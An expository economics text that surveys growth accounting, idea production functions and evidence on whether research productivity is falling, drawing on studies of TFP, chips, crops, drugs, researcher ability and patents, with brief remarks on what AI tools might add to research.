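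Charles Jones's *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) uses the same correction. In his data, the ratio of capital to output fell by only 0.15 percent a year from 1950 to 1993, so the assumption that capital keeps pace with output fits that period well. It fits less well since 1987, with capital per hour growing 2.5 percent a year and output per hour 2.0 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At the capital share implied by the Bureau's figures, capital's faster growth explains about 0.2 of the 0.9 points of capital deepening. The other 0.7 is what one would expect if capital had only kept pace with output. Some of the 0.2 may also come from research, since computers became much cheaper for their power and firms bought many of them.

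### Crediting research with the whole residual

Even after the correction, more than half of growth has some other source. Jones gets a much larger share for research because he assumes that essentially all growth not due to schooling comes from new ideas produced by researchers in the United States, France, West Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Average schooling among American adults rose from about 8.5 years in 1950 to 12.5 in 1993. At 7 percent more output for each year of school, this accounts for 0.63 of the 2.0 percentage points of annual growth in output per hour. In his model, an idea from any of the five countries is immediately available everywhere.

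In those five countries, the share of workers doing research more than quadrupled. Jones attributes 0.97 percentage points of U.S. growth, or about half, to this increase. Growth in the five countries' labor force, which also added researchers, accounts for another 0.32 points. Together, these two sources of research growth explain about two thirds of U.S. growth.

Jones obtained the 0.97 by setting the link between researchers and ideas to the strength that made the parts add up to observed growth. A separate statistical analysis suggested that the link could be a little stronger or much weaker. When he assumed that a quarter of growth came from outside the model, schooling and the rising share of researchers still explained at least 60 percent, compared with 80 percent in the main version.

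The research data are another weak point. Official counts classify less than 1 percent of workers as researchers and mostly exclude people without the equivalent of a four-year degree, so, as Jones notes, they probably missed the work of the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. But companies also made research more formal over these decades, so some of the measured increase may be existing work relabeled as research. And because Jones's equation has no separate term for research methods, any gain from better instruments appears as an effect of the growing number of researchers.

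The Bureau and Jones disagree mainly about how much unexplained TFP growth to attribute to research. The Bureau attributes only as much as an estimated return to research supports, while Jones attributes almost everything left over after schooling. The true share is probably somewhere between the two, but the available data are not enough to determine where.

Jones's accounting implies that once schooling and the share of people in research stop rising, growth in output per hour would eventually fall from 2 percent a year to about 0.3 percent, unless better research methods make up some of the difference. The remaining 0.3 percent comes from a growing labor force.

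Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers made an even stronger assumption in 2020, that R&D produces all economic growth. Clancy (2025) describes their calculation in *May 2025 Updates*. If the United States stopped all R&D for a year, it would save about 2.7 percent of a year's output but miss a year's growth of 1.8 percent, leaving output 1.8 percent lower in every later year. Each 2.7 spent on R&D therefore yields 1.8 a year, a social return of 67 percent. This figure includes every spillover within the country, because it divides all growth by all research spending. If R&D produced only a third of growth, the return would be about 22 percent.

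Clancy also reports a later paper in which Fieldhouse and Mertens compare Jones and Summers's 67 percent with their own, much higher estimate. They divide postwar research spending into private (54 percent of spending, with a 55 percent return), defense (26 percent, with a 25 percent return) and nondefense public research (20 percent, with a 175 percent return). The weighted average return is 71 percent, close to Jones and Summers's figure. The 25 percent for defense is a guess consistent with Fieldhouse and Mertens's inconclusive results.

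The two returns are calculated with different assumptions about how knowledge ages, so their agreement doesn't confirm that research produces all growth. Jones and Summers's main calculation treats each year's gain as permanent. Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimated returns apply to net additions to the research stock, after subtracting outdated knowledge. Many economists assume that the stock loses 15 percent of its value a year. If it also grows by 3.4 percent a year, about four fifths of research spending only replaces lost value. Each dollar can then earn a very high return while research as a whole adds only a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth.

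Much therefore depends on how quickly knowledge loses value, and the rate may differ between a firm and the economy. A drug company's patent expires, but other people can keep using what the patent disclosed. For this reason, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that spillovers fade more slowly than the value of research to its owner.

### What goes into research

Research also requires equipment, materials, buildings and computing. Economists can apply growth accounting inside research to compare these inputs with staff:

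growth of research inputs = (labor share × growth of research staff) + (non-labor share × growth of other inputs)

The shares are fractions of research costs. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (Ekerdt 2024) applies this kind of decomposition to the idea production function for the United States. It attributes at least 77 percent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to non-labor inputs, which grew much faster than the research workforce.

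If staff and non-labor inputs together explain all the growth, non-labor inputs must grow a little more than three times as fast as staff to explain 77 percent of it when they make up half of costs, and almost seven times as fast when they make up a third. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to the cost shares and to the price index that converts spending on equipment into a quantity.

Ekerdt argues that the rising share of people in research does not fully explain the pattern. In a standard semi-endogenous model, the number of researchers eventually grows only as fast as the population, but spending on other inputs can grow with the whole economy. Equipment would therefore keep growing faster than staff even after the share of people in research stopped rising.

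A large non-labor share of research costs does not imply a large equipment share, however, because non-labor costs include much more than equipment. According to NCSES, the U.S. government's statistical agency for science and engineering, pay and benefits made up 56 percent of domestic R&D costs in 2023 at companies with fewer than ten employees. Payments to others for R&D made up 16 percent, and much of that presumably covered salaries too. Materials made up about 8 percent, and equipment purchases and depreciation together made up 3 percent. Very small companies are unlikely to own the most expensive research equipment, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

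*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) puts capital's share at about 20 percent in research organizations, compared with 45 percent in the U.S. economy. It assumes that managers choose the cheapest mix of inputs and pay competitive prices for both. University laboratories, which depend on grants and underpaid graduate students, may not fit that assumption well.

Ekerdt also estimates the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in research, and the results favor a value below one. In that case, growth in ideas slows whenever one input keeps growing faster than the other. Suppose staff grow 2 percent a year, equipment grows 6 percent, and each starts with half the weight. Their combined effect grows 4 percent a year at first. At an elasticity of 0.75, this falls to about 3.4 percent after 50 years and 2.8 percent after 100, because the extra equipment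 adds less and less without enough people to use it. Growth would slow this way even if the remaining ideas were no harder to find.

### Is research capital scarce?

Growiec and colleagues studied the same two inputs and concluded that research capital has become scarce. Using U.S. data from 1968 to 2019, they measured new ideas by patent applications, and research labor by survey data on people in scientific, engineering, technical, computing and health occupations. They calculated research capital from past R&D investment, depreciating the stock by 15 percent a year. They then estimated an idea production function together with an equation for how much research organizations spend on each input, given researchers' wages and the cost of capital.

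The elasticity is 0.76 and 0.79 in their preferred versions, which also let the productivity of each input change over time. Research labor became about 1.1 percent more productive a year. The productivity of research capital fell until the early 1980s, rose until the 2000s and then leveled off, with an average decline of 1.3 to 1.6 percent a year.

Growiec and colleagues combine these estimates to conclude that research capital has become scarcer relative to research labor. After adjusting for productivity, capital grew about 2 percent a year and labor about 3.2 percent. Without that adjustment, capital grew faster, at 3.4 percent a year compared with 2.1 percent for labor. On this view, researchers need ever more and better capital to find ideas, but the ideas themselves are not getting harder to find. Growiec and colleagues suggest that governments subsidize research capital instead of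 concentrating on hiring more researchers.

The weakest part of this argument is its measure of research capital, which adds up past R&D investment. That investment consists largely of researchers' pay. It also omits most large instruments, because U.S. statisticians mostly record spending on major research facilities and equipment under equipment or structures rather than R&D, as Fieldhouse and Mertens point out. Growiec and colleagues give the Very Large Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider as examples of research capital, but their data would capture little spending on American projects like these. The series is closer to a stock of past research than a stock of laboratory equipment. Their elasticity may therefore reflect how well current researchers can substitute for past research more than how well instruments can substitute for people.

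Patents are also an uncertain measure of ideas. Applications surged from the mid-1980s, which could mean that firms invented more or that they patented more of what they invented. In the preferred versions, the wave in the productivity of research capital accounts for the whole surge and the later slowdown. If firms only became more willing to patent, the method would wrongly show a rise in that productivity. Growiec and colleagues note that the rise coincided with the spread of computers and the internet through laboratories, which is also a plausible explanation. They repeated the analysis with TFP and with counts of breakthrough patents and report that the results largely held.

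Patent data can show research productivity rising or falling, depending on how one counts patents. Applications per researcher rose 1.1 percent a year. But if an idea is a percentage addition to the existing stock, as growth models assume, the right measure is applications relative to patents already in force, and that ratio per researcher fell 1.3 percent a year. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* uses the simple count, and that choice alone makes it less likely to find falling research productivity. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, finds many difficulties in choosing any measure of research inputs or output.

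Results also vary with the form of the equation. In the versions without a wave in capital productivity, Growiec and colleagues' estimates of the elasticity ranged from 0.74 to 2.5, and standard tests could not clearly distinguish them from 1. The versions with a wave fit the data much better, but the data cover about 50 years and contain only one such wave. Other parts of the idea production function are just as uncertain. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.10 to 0.85 for how strongly new ideas respond to research inputs. Doubling research inputs raises the flow of ideas by 7 percent at the low end of that range and by 80 percent at the high end.

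Ekerdt agrees with Growiec and colleagues that labor and capital complement each other in research, but their results suggest different shortages. In Ekerdt's data, people are the slow-growing input. If people are scarce, an AI system that does a researcher's job is very valuable. If laboratories and instruments are scarce, a million virtual biologists would spend most of their time waiting for equipment. Growiec and colleagues speculate that AI algorithms may be the most promising kind of research capital, in which case AI would count as capital rather than labor. Which input is scarcer probably differs by field, and neither study's national totals can show those differences.

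### More equipment and better equipment

If the elasticity is between 0.7 and 0.8, there is a limit to how much capital can increase the research output of a fixed number of researchers. The ceiling formula for slow research steps gives this limit, assuming that capital becomes unlimited and people keep doing the same tasks. The table uses capital shares of 20 percent, as in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, and one third, as in one of the preferred versions of Growiec and colleagues' model.

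| Elasticity | Capital share 20% | Capital share one third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.75 | 2.0 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.80 | 2.4 times | 5.1 times |

Doubling research capital raises research output by about 24 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.75 and capital's share is one third. Improving existing equipment is subject to the same ceilings, unless the equipment takes over tasks that people do now.

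Buying more equipment and inventing better equipment have different costs. A laboratory that wants twice as many DNA sequencers has to pay for twice as many, and so does every other laboratory. But if an engineer designs a sequencer that reads twice as much DNA for the same price, every laboratory that replaces its old machine benefits. The design is nonrival, like any other idea, although creating it was also research that somebody had to pay for.

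Growth accounting can credit the same discoveries to equipment or to research productivity, depending on how it measures equipment. Suppose a new sequencer costs $100,000, the same as the old one, but does twice as much work. A statistician who counts dollars will record no change in equipment and attribute any extra discoveries to higher research productivity. A statistician who adjusts prices for quality will record twice as much equipment and attribute the extra discoveries to more capital.

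This matters most for computers, because official price indexes adjust for their rising power. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates that the capital services American businesses get from computers grew 14.3 percent a year from 1987 to 2024. Much of that growth reflects better computers, though businesses also bought more of them. The rate was 3.1 percent for a group that includes medical and other instruments. The same adjustment applied to research would count faster chips as an increase in non-labor inputs, even if laboratories spent no more on computing.

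Ekerdt's 77 percent therefore does not measure how much of the growth in ideas came from better tools. It covers everything laboratories bought, including ordinary supplies, and may count some improvements in equipment as additional equipment. It also leaves out methods that nobody sells. A plant breeder who adopted the double cross after reading about it in 1918 needed no new equipment, so the extra hybrids would count as higher research productivity.

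## Industry and national figures on falling research productivity

Better methods raise research productivity, and the exhaustion of easier ideas lowers it. Economists can measure only the combined result. The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who calculated the same ratio for the American economy and for several industries:

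research productivity = growth rate of A / effective number of researchers

Here A can be TFP, the number of transistors on a chip or corn yield per acre. If the ratio stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing by the same percentage every year, as in Romer's model. Bloom and colleagues found that the ratio falls almost everywhere. They remark that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper.

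Most research data record spending rather than the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues convert spending into a number of "effective researchers" by dividing it by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. A company that spends $10 million on research when that average is $50,000 has 200 effective researchers, whatever mix of staff, equipment and supplies it bought. If it later spends $40 million when the average is $100,000, it has 400. If spending were adjusted only for inflation, measured research effort would rise whenever the country got richer, even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Dividing by wages also gives weaker researchers less weight, because they earn less.

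### The economy, chips and crops

Bloom and colleagues measure ideas for the whole economy by TFP growth in each decade, and effort by investment in "intellectual property products", a national accounts category that is mostly R&D but also includes software, music, books and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. Most of the fall reflects the rise in effort, since TFP growth slowed by a factor of less than two. If research productivity had stayed constant, the rise in effort would have increased TFP growth from, say, 1.5 percent a year to about 35 percent.

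The 1930s are a weak starting point because statisticians probably missed much of the informal research of that time. From the 1960s to the 2000s, research productivity fell 8-fold. Other rich countries show the same pattern. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026) reports that the number of researchers in 18 of them doubled between 1980 and 2010, while TFP growth stayed near 1 percent a year until 2000 and then dropped.

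Computer chips give a cleaner measure of output. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35 percent a year known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues added up the semiconductor research of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. By 2014, each doubling took 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971. The published article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), also gives this figure.

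The size of the increase in semiconductor research depends on whose research is counted. The narrowest industry-wide measure, which weights each company's spending by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, shows an 8-fold increase, and a broad one shows a 26-fold increase. Intel's research alone grew 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so its increase mostly reflects its growth from a small company into a large one.

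The definition of research effort matters even more for crops. Between 1969 and 2009, research on better corn seed rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 52-fold. If effort also includes work on herbicides and pesticides, research rose 5-fold and productivity fell 12-fold. For cotton, the wider definition turns a decline in research productivity into a rise of 1.3 percent a year. Throughout this period, corn breeders had the hybrid method that Griliches studied, and they later gained genetic engineering, but a given research effort produced smaller and smaller percentage increases in corn yields.

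In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure output by the years of life saved as death rates from a disease fall, and effort by the number of scientific publications about it. For all cancers, years saved per publication fell by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006, while years saved per published clinical trial fell by a factor of 4.8. Both ratios rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Publications are an unusual measure of effort, since other studies treat them as output. If word processors and databases made papers easier to write, a rising count would overstate the growth in research effort.

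Bloom and colleagues also examined American listed companies, in case these industries were unrepresentative. They measured research effort by R&D spending, and the output of ideas by growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker. Averaged across the samples, research productivity fell about 9 percent a year, and it was close to constant in fewer than 5 percent of firms. Sales grow for many reasons besides new ideas, so this is the least direct of their measures. The main sample also leaves out firms whose sales shrank, but research productivity still falls when Bloom and colleagues include them.

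### Estimates of β

Dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the growth rate of A gives an estimate of β, the exponent that sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. For chips, the estimate is 7 percent divided by 35 percent, or 0.2. The table gives estimates from the 2017 paper. The last column gives 2^(1/β), the factor by which A would eventually be higher if a new tool doubled research productivity once.

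| Case | Years | Research productivity, change per year | β | Eventual gain in A from one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 23% |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 32 times |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 10% |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 17% |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | 12% |
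| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 3.8 | 20% |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 11% |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | 21% |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 32% |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | not defined |
| Listed firms, sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 88% |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have the lowest positive β. Demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept expanding their research, which brought very fast progress but used up the easier improvements sooner. A new tool can therefore still be valuable in a field where research productivity has fallen steeply. By these estimates, the same doubling is worth far more in chips than in corn.

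The estimates are rough because each is the ratio of two long-run averages and treats the growing stock of ideas as the only cause of the decline. Defining effort differently can also change β by more than a third, as the corn rows show.

### What the ratio shows about tools

Money spent on equipment counts as research effort. A $200,000 microscope counts as four effective researchers when graduates earn $50,000 and as two when they earn $100,000. As with the DNA sequencer described earlier, improvements to equipment that don't raise its price appear as higher research productivity. Advances from other fields also raise measured productivity. Bloom and colleagues give the example of a discovery in materials science that improves chips, which would count as higher research productivity in semiconductors.

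The measured declines therefore already include the gains from decades of better instruments, software and computers. Chip engineers in 2014 had far more powerful computers than any in 1971, yet each doubling took 18 times as much effort as in 1971. If those computers and other tools made each engineer five times as productive, the underlying problem became 90 times as hard. The true multiple is unknown because the ratio reflects both the quality of methods and the difficulty of the remaining ideas, and cannot separate them.

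Without research tools, growth would have been slower or research would have cost more, but the tools did not improve quickly enough for a fixed research workforce to sustain steady growth. At the economy-wide rate of decline in research productivity, that would have required methods to improve about 5 percentage points a year faster than they did, equivalent to an extra doubling of research productivity about every 13 years. If AI doubled research productivity once, it would offset about 13 years of the decline.

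### Drug discovery

In drug research, output per dollar fell for decades while laboratory tools became much better. Jack Scannell and co-authors found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backward. Over the same period, it became far cheaper to sequence DNA and to screen large numbers of compounds for activity against a disease.

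Bloom and colleagues found a smaller decline. They divided the number of new molecular entities, the Food and Drug Administration's term for genuinely new drugs, by the number of effective researchers, which rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per effective researcher had fallen 11-fold by 2007, whereas halving every nine years would have meant a 17-fold fall. One reason for the difference is that graduates' incomes rose faster than prices, so research effort grows less when spending is divided by wages instead of adjusted for inflation.

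The trend reversed after 2007. By 2014, approvals per effective researcher had more than doubled from their low point, though they were still about a fifth of the 1970 level. The recovery began before the AI tools of the 2020s existed, so a rise in approvals since those tools appeared would not by itself be evidence that AI caused it. Counting approvals also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor addition to an existing group of drugs.

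Scannell and co-authors proposed several causes. One is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to improve on every good drug already available, many of them now cheap generics. A songwriter would face the same difficulty if every new song had to beat the Beatles and their records were free. Another proposed cause is that regulators became more cautious. Both make approval harder to earn, whatever tools a laboratory has. Scannell and co-authors also suggested that companies may have put too much faith in tools for testing more compounds more quickly.

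Scannell and Jim Bosley developed that idea in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). In their model, each compound has a true value to patients, which nobody knows in advance, and a score on a laboratory test. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between the two, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one.

A simplified version shows why validity matters so much. A company tests many compounds and develops the one with the highest score. If scores and true values both follow a bell curve, then

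expected true value of the chosen compound = predictive validity × expected top score

with both values in standard deviations above the average compound. The top score rises very slowly as the company tests more compounds. The best of 1,000 scores about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million scores about 4.9. A thousandfold increase in testing therefore raises the top score by only half, whereas any loss of validity reduces the result in full proportion.

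| Compounds tested | Validity 0.4 | Validity 0.5 | Validity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

A company that tests 1,000 compounds with a validity of 0.6 does as well as one that tests a million with a validity of 0.4. If a company starts with 1,000 compounds and a validity of 0.5, a drop in validity to 0.4 cancels the gain from testing twenty times as many compounds. In Scannell and Bosley's fuller model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation could similarly offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds tested.

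They also explain why validity might decline even as laboratories improve. A good test leads to good drugs, and once doctors can treat a disease well, companies have less reason to keep researching it. Whether a drug kills bacteria in a dish is a fairly good guide to whether it will work as an antibiotic in patients, and companies found many antibiotics that way. For Alzheimer's disease, companies still depend on animal tests that have been poor guides to how drugs work in people.

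The model shows that a small loss of validity could explain a large fall in output, but not that such a loss occurred. Direct evidence is scarce because companies rarely give patients the compounds that failed in the laboratory, so nobody learns how many would have worked. In the model, an AI program that better predicts how patients will respond (a move to the right in the table) brings much larger gains than one that screens compounds faster (a move down).

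### Percentages or fixed amounts

Bloom and colleagues' ratio treats a constant percentage improvement as a constant flow of ideas. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on their 2017 paper, questioned that benchmark. Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) argues that TFP grows by roughly equal amounts over time, not by equal percentages. If each idea adds a fixed amount to productivity, percentage growth slows as productivity rises, even if researchers remain just as good at finding ideas.

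In the idea production function, this benchmark corresponds to a β of 1, because each researcher then adds the same amount to A every year. Research productivity still falls by this measure, but by less. At 1.5 percent growth a year, TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, while its growth rate fell by a little less than half, so the amount added each year rose by about 60 percent. Research effort rose 23-fold, so the amount added per effective researcher fell about 14-fold, compared with a 41-fold fall when growth is measured in percentages.

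Counting transistors instead of doublings reverses the conclusion for chips. By 2014 a chip held about three million times as many transistors as in 1971, so each effective researcher was adding more than 100,000 times as many. Whether chip ideas became harder to find depends on whether a doubling or a transistor counts as an idea. The drug figures don't have this problem, because Bloom and colleagues counted approvals rather than percentage growth in approvals and still found that research productivity fell.

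The choice of measure also affects what counts as success for a new tool. If people care about percentage growth in income, the 41-fold figure is relevant because it measures how much more research each percentage point takes. It is much weaker evidence that scientists have become less able to discover things.

TFP also reflects influences other than ideas, as the growth accounts show, but these would have to be enormous to explain the whole decline. For research productivity to have stayed constant, ideas would need to have raised TFP about 41 times as fast in the 2000s as the official figures show. The chip and crop results avoid this problem because they don't use TFP.

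Errors in measuring effort are harder to dismiss. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that established firms may have shifted toward "defensive" research, meant to protect their market position rather than improve their products. That shift would lower measured research productivity even if useful ideas were no harder to find. Better tools might then only make defensive research cheaper.

### The ability of researchers

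The research workforce has grown so much that new researchers may be less able, on average, than earlier ones. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021. They regard this part of the decline in research productivity as temporary, because it should end when the share of people working in research stops rising.

They infer researchers' ability from their pay. The share of workers in research rose mainly because many more people went to college. Over the same decades, the spread of earnings among researchers widened, as one would expect if research was drawing in less able people. Researchers who leave for other graduate jobs also tend to earn less before leaving than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work are less able than the average researcher.

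The estimate depends heavily on that interpretation of pay, and Ekerdt and Wu's own tests show that it is especially sensitive to the change in the spread of earnings. Pay among graduates could also have spread out for reasons unrelated to who became a researcher, such as larger rewards for the most successful people. Scores on a U.S. military aptitude test give some independent support. Of two groups of young Americans who became scientists and engineers, the later group had lower and more varied scores, while other workers' scores showed no such change.

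Bloom and colleagues' figures may already account for part of the decline in researchers' average ability, since lower-paid researchers count for less. But researchers' pay is measured relative to that of male graduates in general, so if the average ability of all graduates falls, the benchmark falls too and hides the change. Ekerdt and Wu attribute almost the entire decline in researchers' ability to the expansion of college education, so the adjustment may miss most of it. If it misses all of it, the 8-fold fall in research productivity since the 1960s shrinks to roughly 4-fold.

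Adjusting for ability matters for research tools mainly because it lowers β. In the earlier example, research effort grows 3 percent a year and TFP grows 1 percent, so β is 3. A 52.6 percent fall in ability over 61 years is about 1.2 percent a year, so effort adjusted for ability grows only 1.8 percent a year, and β is 1.8. A tool that doubles research productivity then eventually raises TFP by 47 percent, compared with 26 percent before the adjustment. In a draft that estimated a slightly smaller decline, 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) calculated that the adjustment makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high.

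Unmeasured improvement in methods biases β in the other direction. Here, an improvement of 1 percent a year would bring β back up to 2.8.

### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that research productivity could also fall because each generation has more to learn, even if researchers' ability stays the same. He documented that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams. In his account, people need longer to reach the frontier of a field, and each masters a smaller part of it.

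The extra years of study account for only a little of the decline. A researcher who finishes training at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 works 35 years instead of 40, a loss of one eighth. Narrower expertise could reduce output much more. If a project that one person used to complete now takes four specialists, output per researcher falls by three quarters, even before counting the time they spend coordinating.

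The two explanations are hard to separate in the data. Ekerdt and Wu report that the patents of inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those of inventors who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They note that this could reflect lower ability or less useful experience in fields where there is more to learn. The difference matters for AI because a program that lets a chemist use statistics or genetics without years of study would directly reduce the burden of knowledge, while a faster screening machine would not.

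### Falling research productivity and future growth

Growth can continue while research productivity falls, because growth equals research productivity multiplied by research effort. For most of the twentieth century, effort rose nearly as fast as research productivity fell. In semi-endogenous models, the decline is partly caused by past discoveries, since each one leaves one fewer to make. If chip companies had stopped doing research in 1971, chips would not have improved, and ideas for improving them would not have become harder to find.

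Even if research effort stopped growing and methods stopped improving, growth would decline gradually. With a β of 3.4, TFP growth would fall from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent after about 29 years and to 0.25 percent after about 88 years.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. They suggest that slower growth in research inputs may have contributed to the productivity slowdown of the early twenty-first century. Neither population growth nor a rising share of workers in research can sustain that doubling for long. Unless methods start improving faster than they did in the past, the additional effort will have to come from other countries or from machines.

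## What firm, patent and citation records show about research productivity

The industry figures measure ideas by their results, such as higher crop yields or faster TFP growth. But a good idea has little effect if few people use it. The Asterisk magazine article *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of breeders who keep producing better seed that farmers don't plant. Yields stop rising and research productivity appears to fall, although the breeders are as inventive as ever. To tell whether good ideas are getting harder to find or are going unused, economists need to measure ideas separately from growth.

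In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked U.S. patents to Census Bureau records of private nonfarm businesses with employees from 1977 to 2021. They use patents to measure ideas, and examine how much research spending each patent takes and how strongly a firm's patents predict its growth. The patent counts end with applications filed in 2016 because many later ones were still pending.

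Fort and colleagues adjust research spending for consumer prices. Bloom and colleagues divided spending by graduates' pay, which rose faster than prices. That method would show a smaller increase in effort and a larger rise in patents per unit of effort, so Fort and colleagues' choice of price index biases the results against their conclusion.

### Breakthrough patents

Patents differ enormously in value, so Fort and colleagues use three measures: the number of patents granted, the citations they receive from other firms within five years, and the number of breakthrough patents.

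The breakthrough measure comes from Bryan Kelly and co-authors, who compared the text of millions of patents. A patent scores high if its wording differs from that of patents in the previous five years and resembles that of patents in the next five. Breakthroughs are the top-scoring 5 percent of patents since 1836. According to Asterisk, they include the elevator, the typewriter, the telephone and frozen food.

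The ranking uses each patent's score minus the average score for that year. This keeps general changes in patent language from distorting the comparison, but it would also hide a loss of originality that affected all patents equally.

### Patents and research spending

Between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, patents per research dollar rose by about 50 percent. Citations per dollar also rose, then flattened in the final decade of that period. Breakthroughs per dollar rose sharply during the personal computer and internet boom and then fell steeply, but ended higher than they began. These ratios cover only firms in the government's research surveys. Those firms held 65 percent of patents at the start of the period and 59 percent at the end.

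An average can rise because the mix of firms changes, so Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time. They estimated the elasticity of patents to research spending, the percentage increase in a firm's patents that goes with a 1 percent increase in its accumulated research spending. It rose from 0.26 in 1977–81, when doubling accumulated spending went with about 20 percent more patents, to 0.48 in 2012–16, when doubling it went with about 40 percent more. To include firms outside the surveys, they repeated the analysis with payroll at research laboratories, payroll at professional and management offices, and total payroll. The elasticities were flat or rising in almost every version.

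A firm's patenting could respond more strongly to extra spending (a higher elasticity) even if the firm produced fewer patents than a similar firm did in 1980. Fort and colleagues therefore estimated how average patenting changed after controlling for research inputs and lasting differences between firms. Only two of the 18 versions of this estimate, which used different measures of patents and inputs, showed a statistically significant long-run decline.

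One of those two uses the most conventional measure, patents granted relative to research spending. Fort and colleagues combined the rising elasticity with the falling average and found that patenting grew much more slowly than research spending alone would predict. They concede that this gives some support to the idea that patents are getting harder to find. The decline does not appear when they measure output by citations, and for breakthroughs it appears only in the second half of the period.

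### Why listed firms look worse

Many earlier studies, including part of Bloom and colleagues' work, used data on publicly traded companies because these companies publish their accounts. The results for these companies are less favorable.

| | Firms in Census records | Listed firms |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 2.9 times | more than 4 times |
| Share of U.S. firms' patents covered, start to end | 89% to 85% | 63% to 55% |
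| Patents per research dollar | rose to 1.5 times | ended below the start |
| Citations and breakthroughs per research dollar | rose | rose less |

Invention moved toward firms that the older samples miss. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s, while the share from information companies, which include software and telecommunications firms, reached 37 percent. Small firms' share of patents also rose slightly. Some firms now design products and pay others to make them, so these firms appear in the records as wholesalers or professional services. A study of listed manufacturers would miss more inventions each decade, which could look like falling research productivity.

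But even among listed firms, only the simple count of patents per dollar fell. The choice of sample explains part of the disagreement with Bloom and colleagues, but more of it comes from how each group defines a constant flow of ideas.

### Numbers of ideas and percentage growth

Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher, while Fort and colleagues count patents per dollar. In the idea production function used earlier, the number of new ideas per unit of effort is

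new ideas / S = q × A^(1 − β)

If β is between zero and one, the number of new ideas per unit of effort rises as the stock of ideas grows, even if research methods never improve, while percentage growth per unit of effort falls. If patents measure ideas, rising patents per dollar are therefore evidence against a β well above one, but they don't show that β is zero.

Research spending in the Census records rose 2.9-fold. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, would have stayed constant only if the growth rate of the patent stock had also risen 2.9-fold. Fort and colleagues report that this growth rate rose, with large swings over the past century, but they don't report that it nearly tripled. They also point out that their elasticities predict more patents from more spending, not faster percentage growth in patents.

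### From patents to growth

Fort and colleagues find that patents have become a stronger predictor of firm growth. They should have become a weaker one if firms had kept up their patent numbers by patenting trivial inventions. In 1977–82, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose patent stock grew 10 points faster. By 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points. The association was much smaller when they predicted total sales and controlled for changes in employment, at 0.2 points in the first period and 0.6 in the second, but it still didn't weaken.

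They used the estimates for total sales to divide the growth of patenting firms into parts. The table converts their five-year figures into percentage points a year. The parts may not add up to the total because of rounding.

| | 1977–2002 | 2002–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales growth of patenting firms | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Predicted by patents | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predicted by employment | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | 0.9 | 0.3 |

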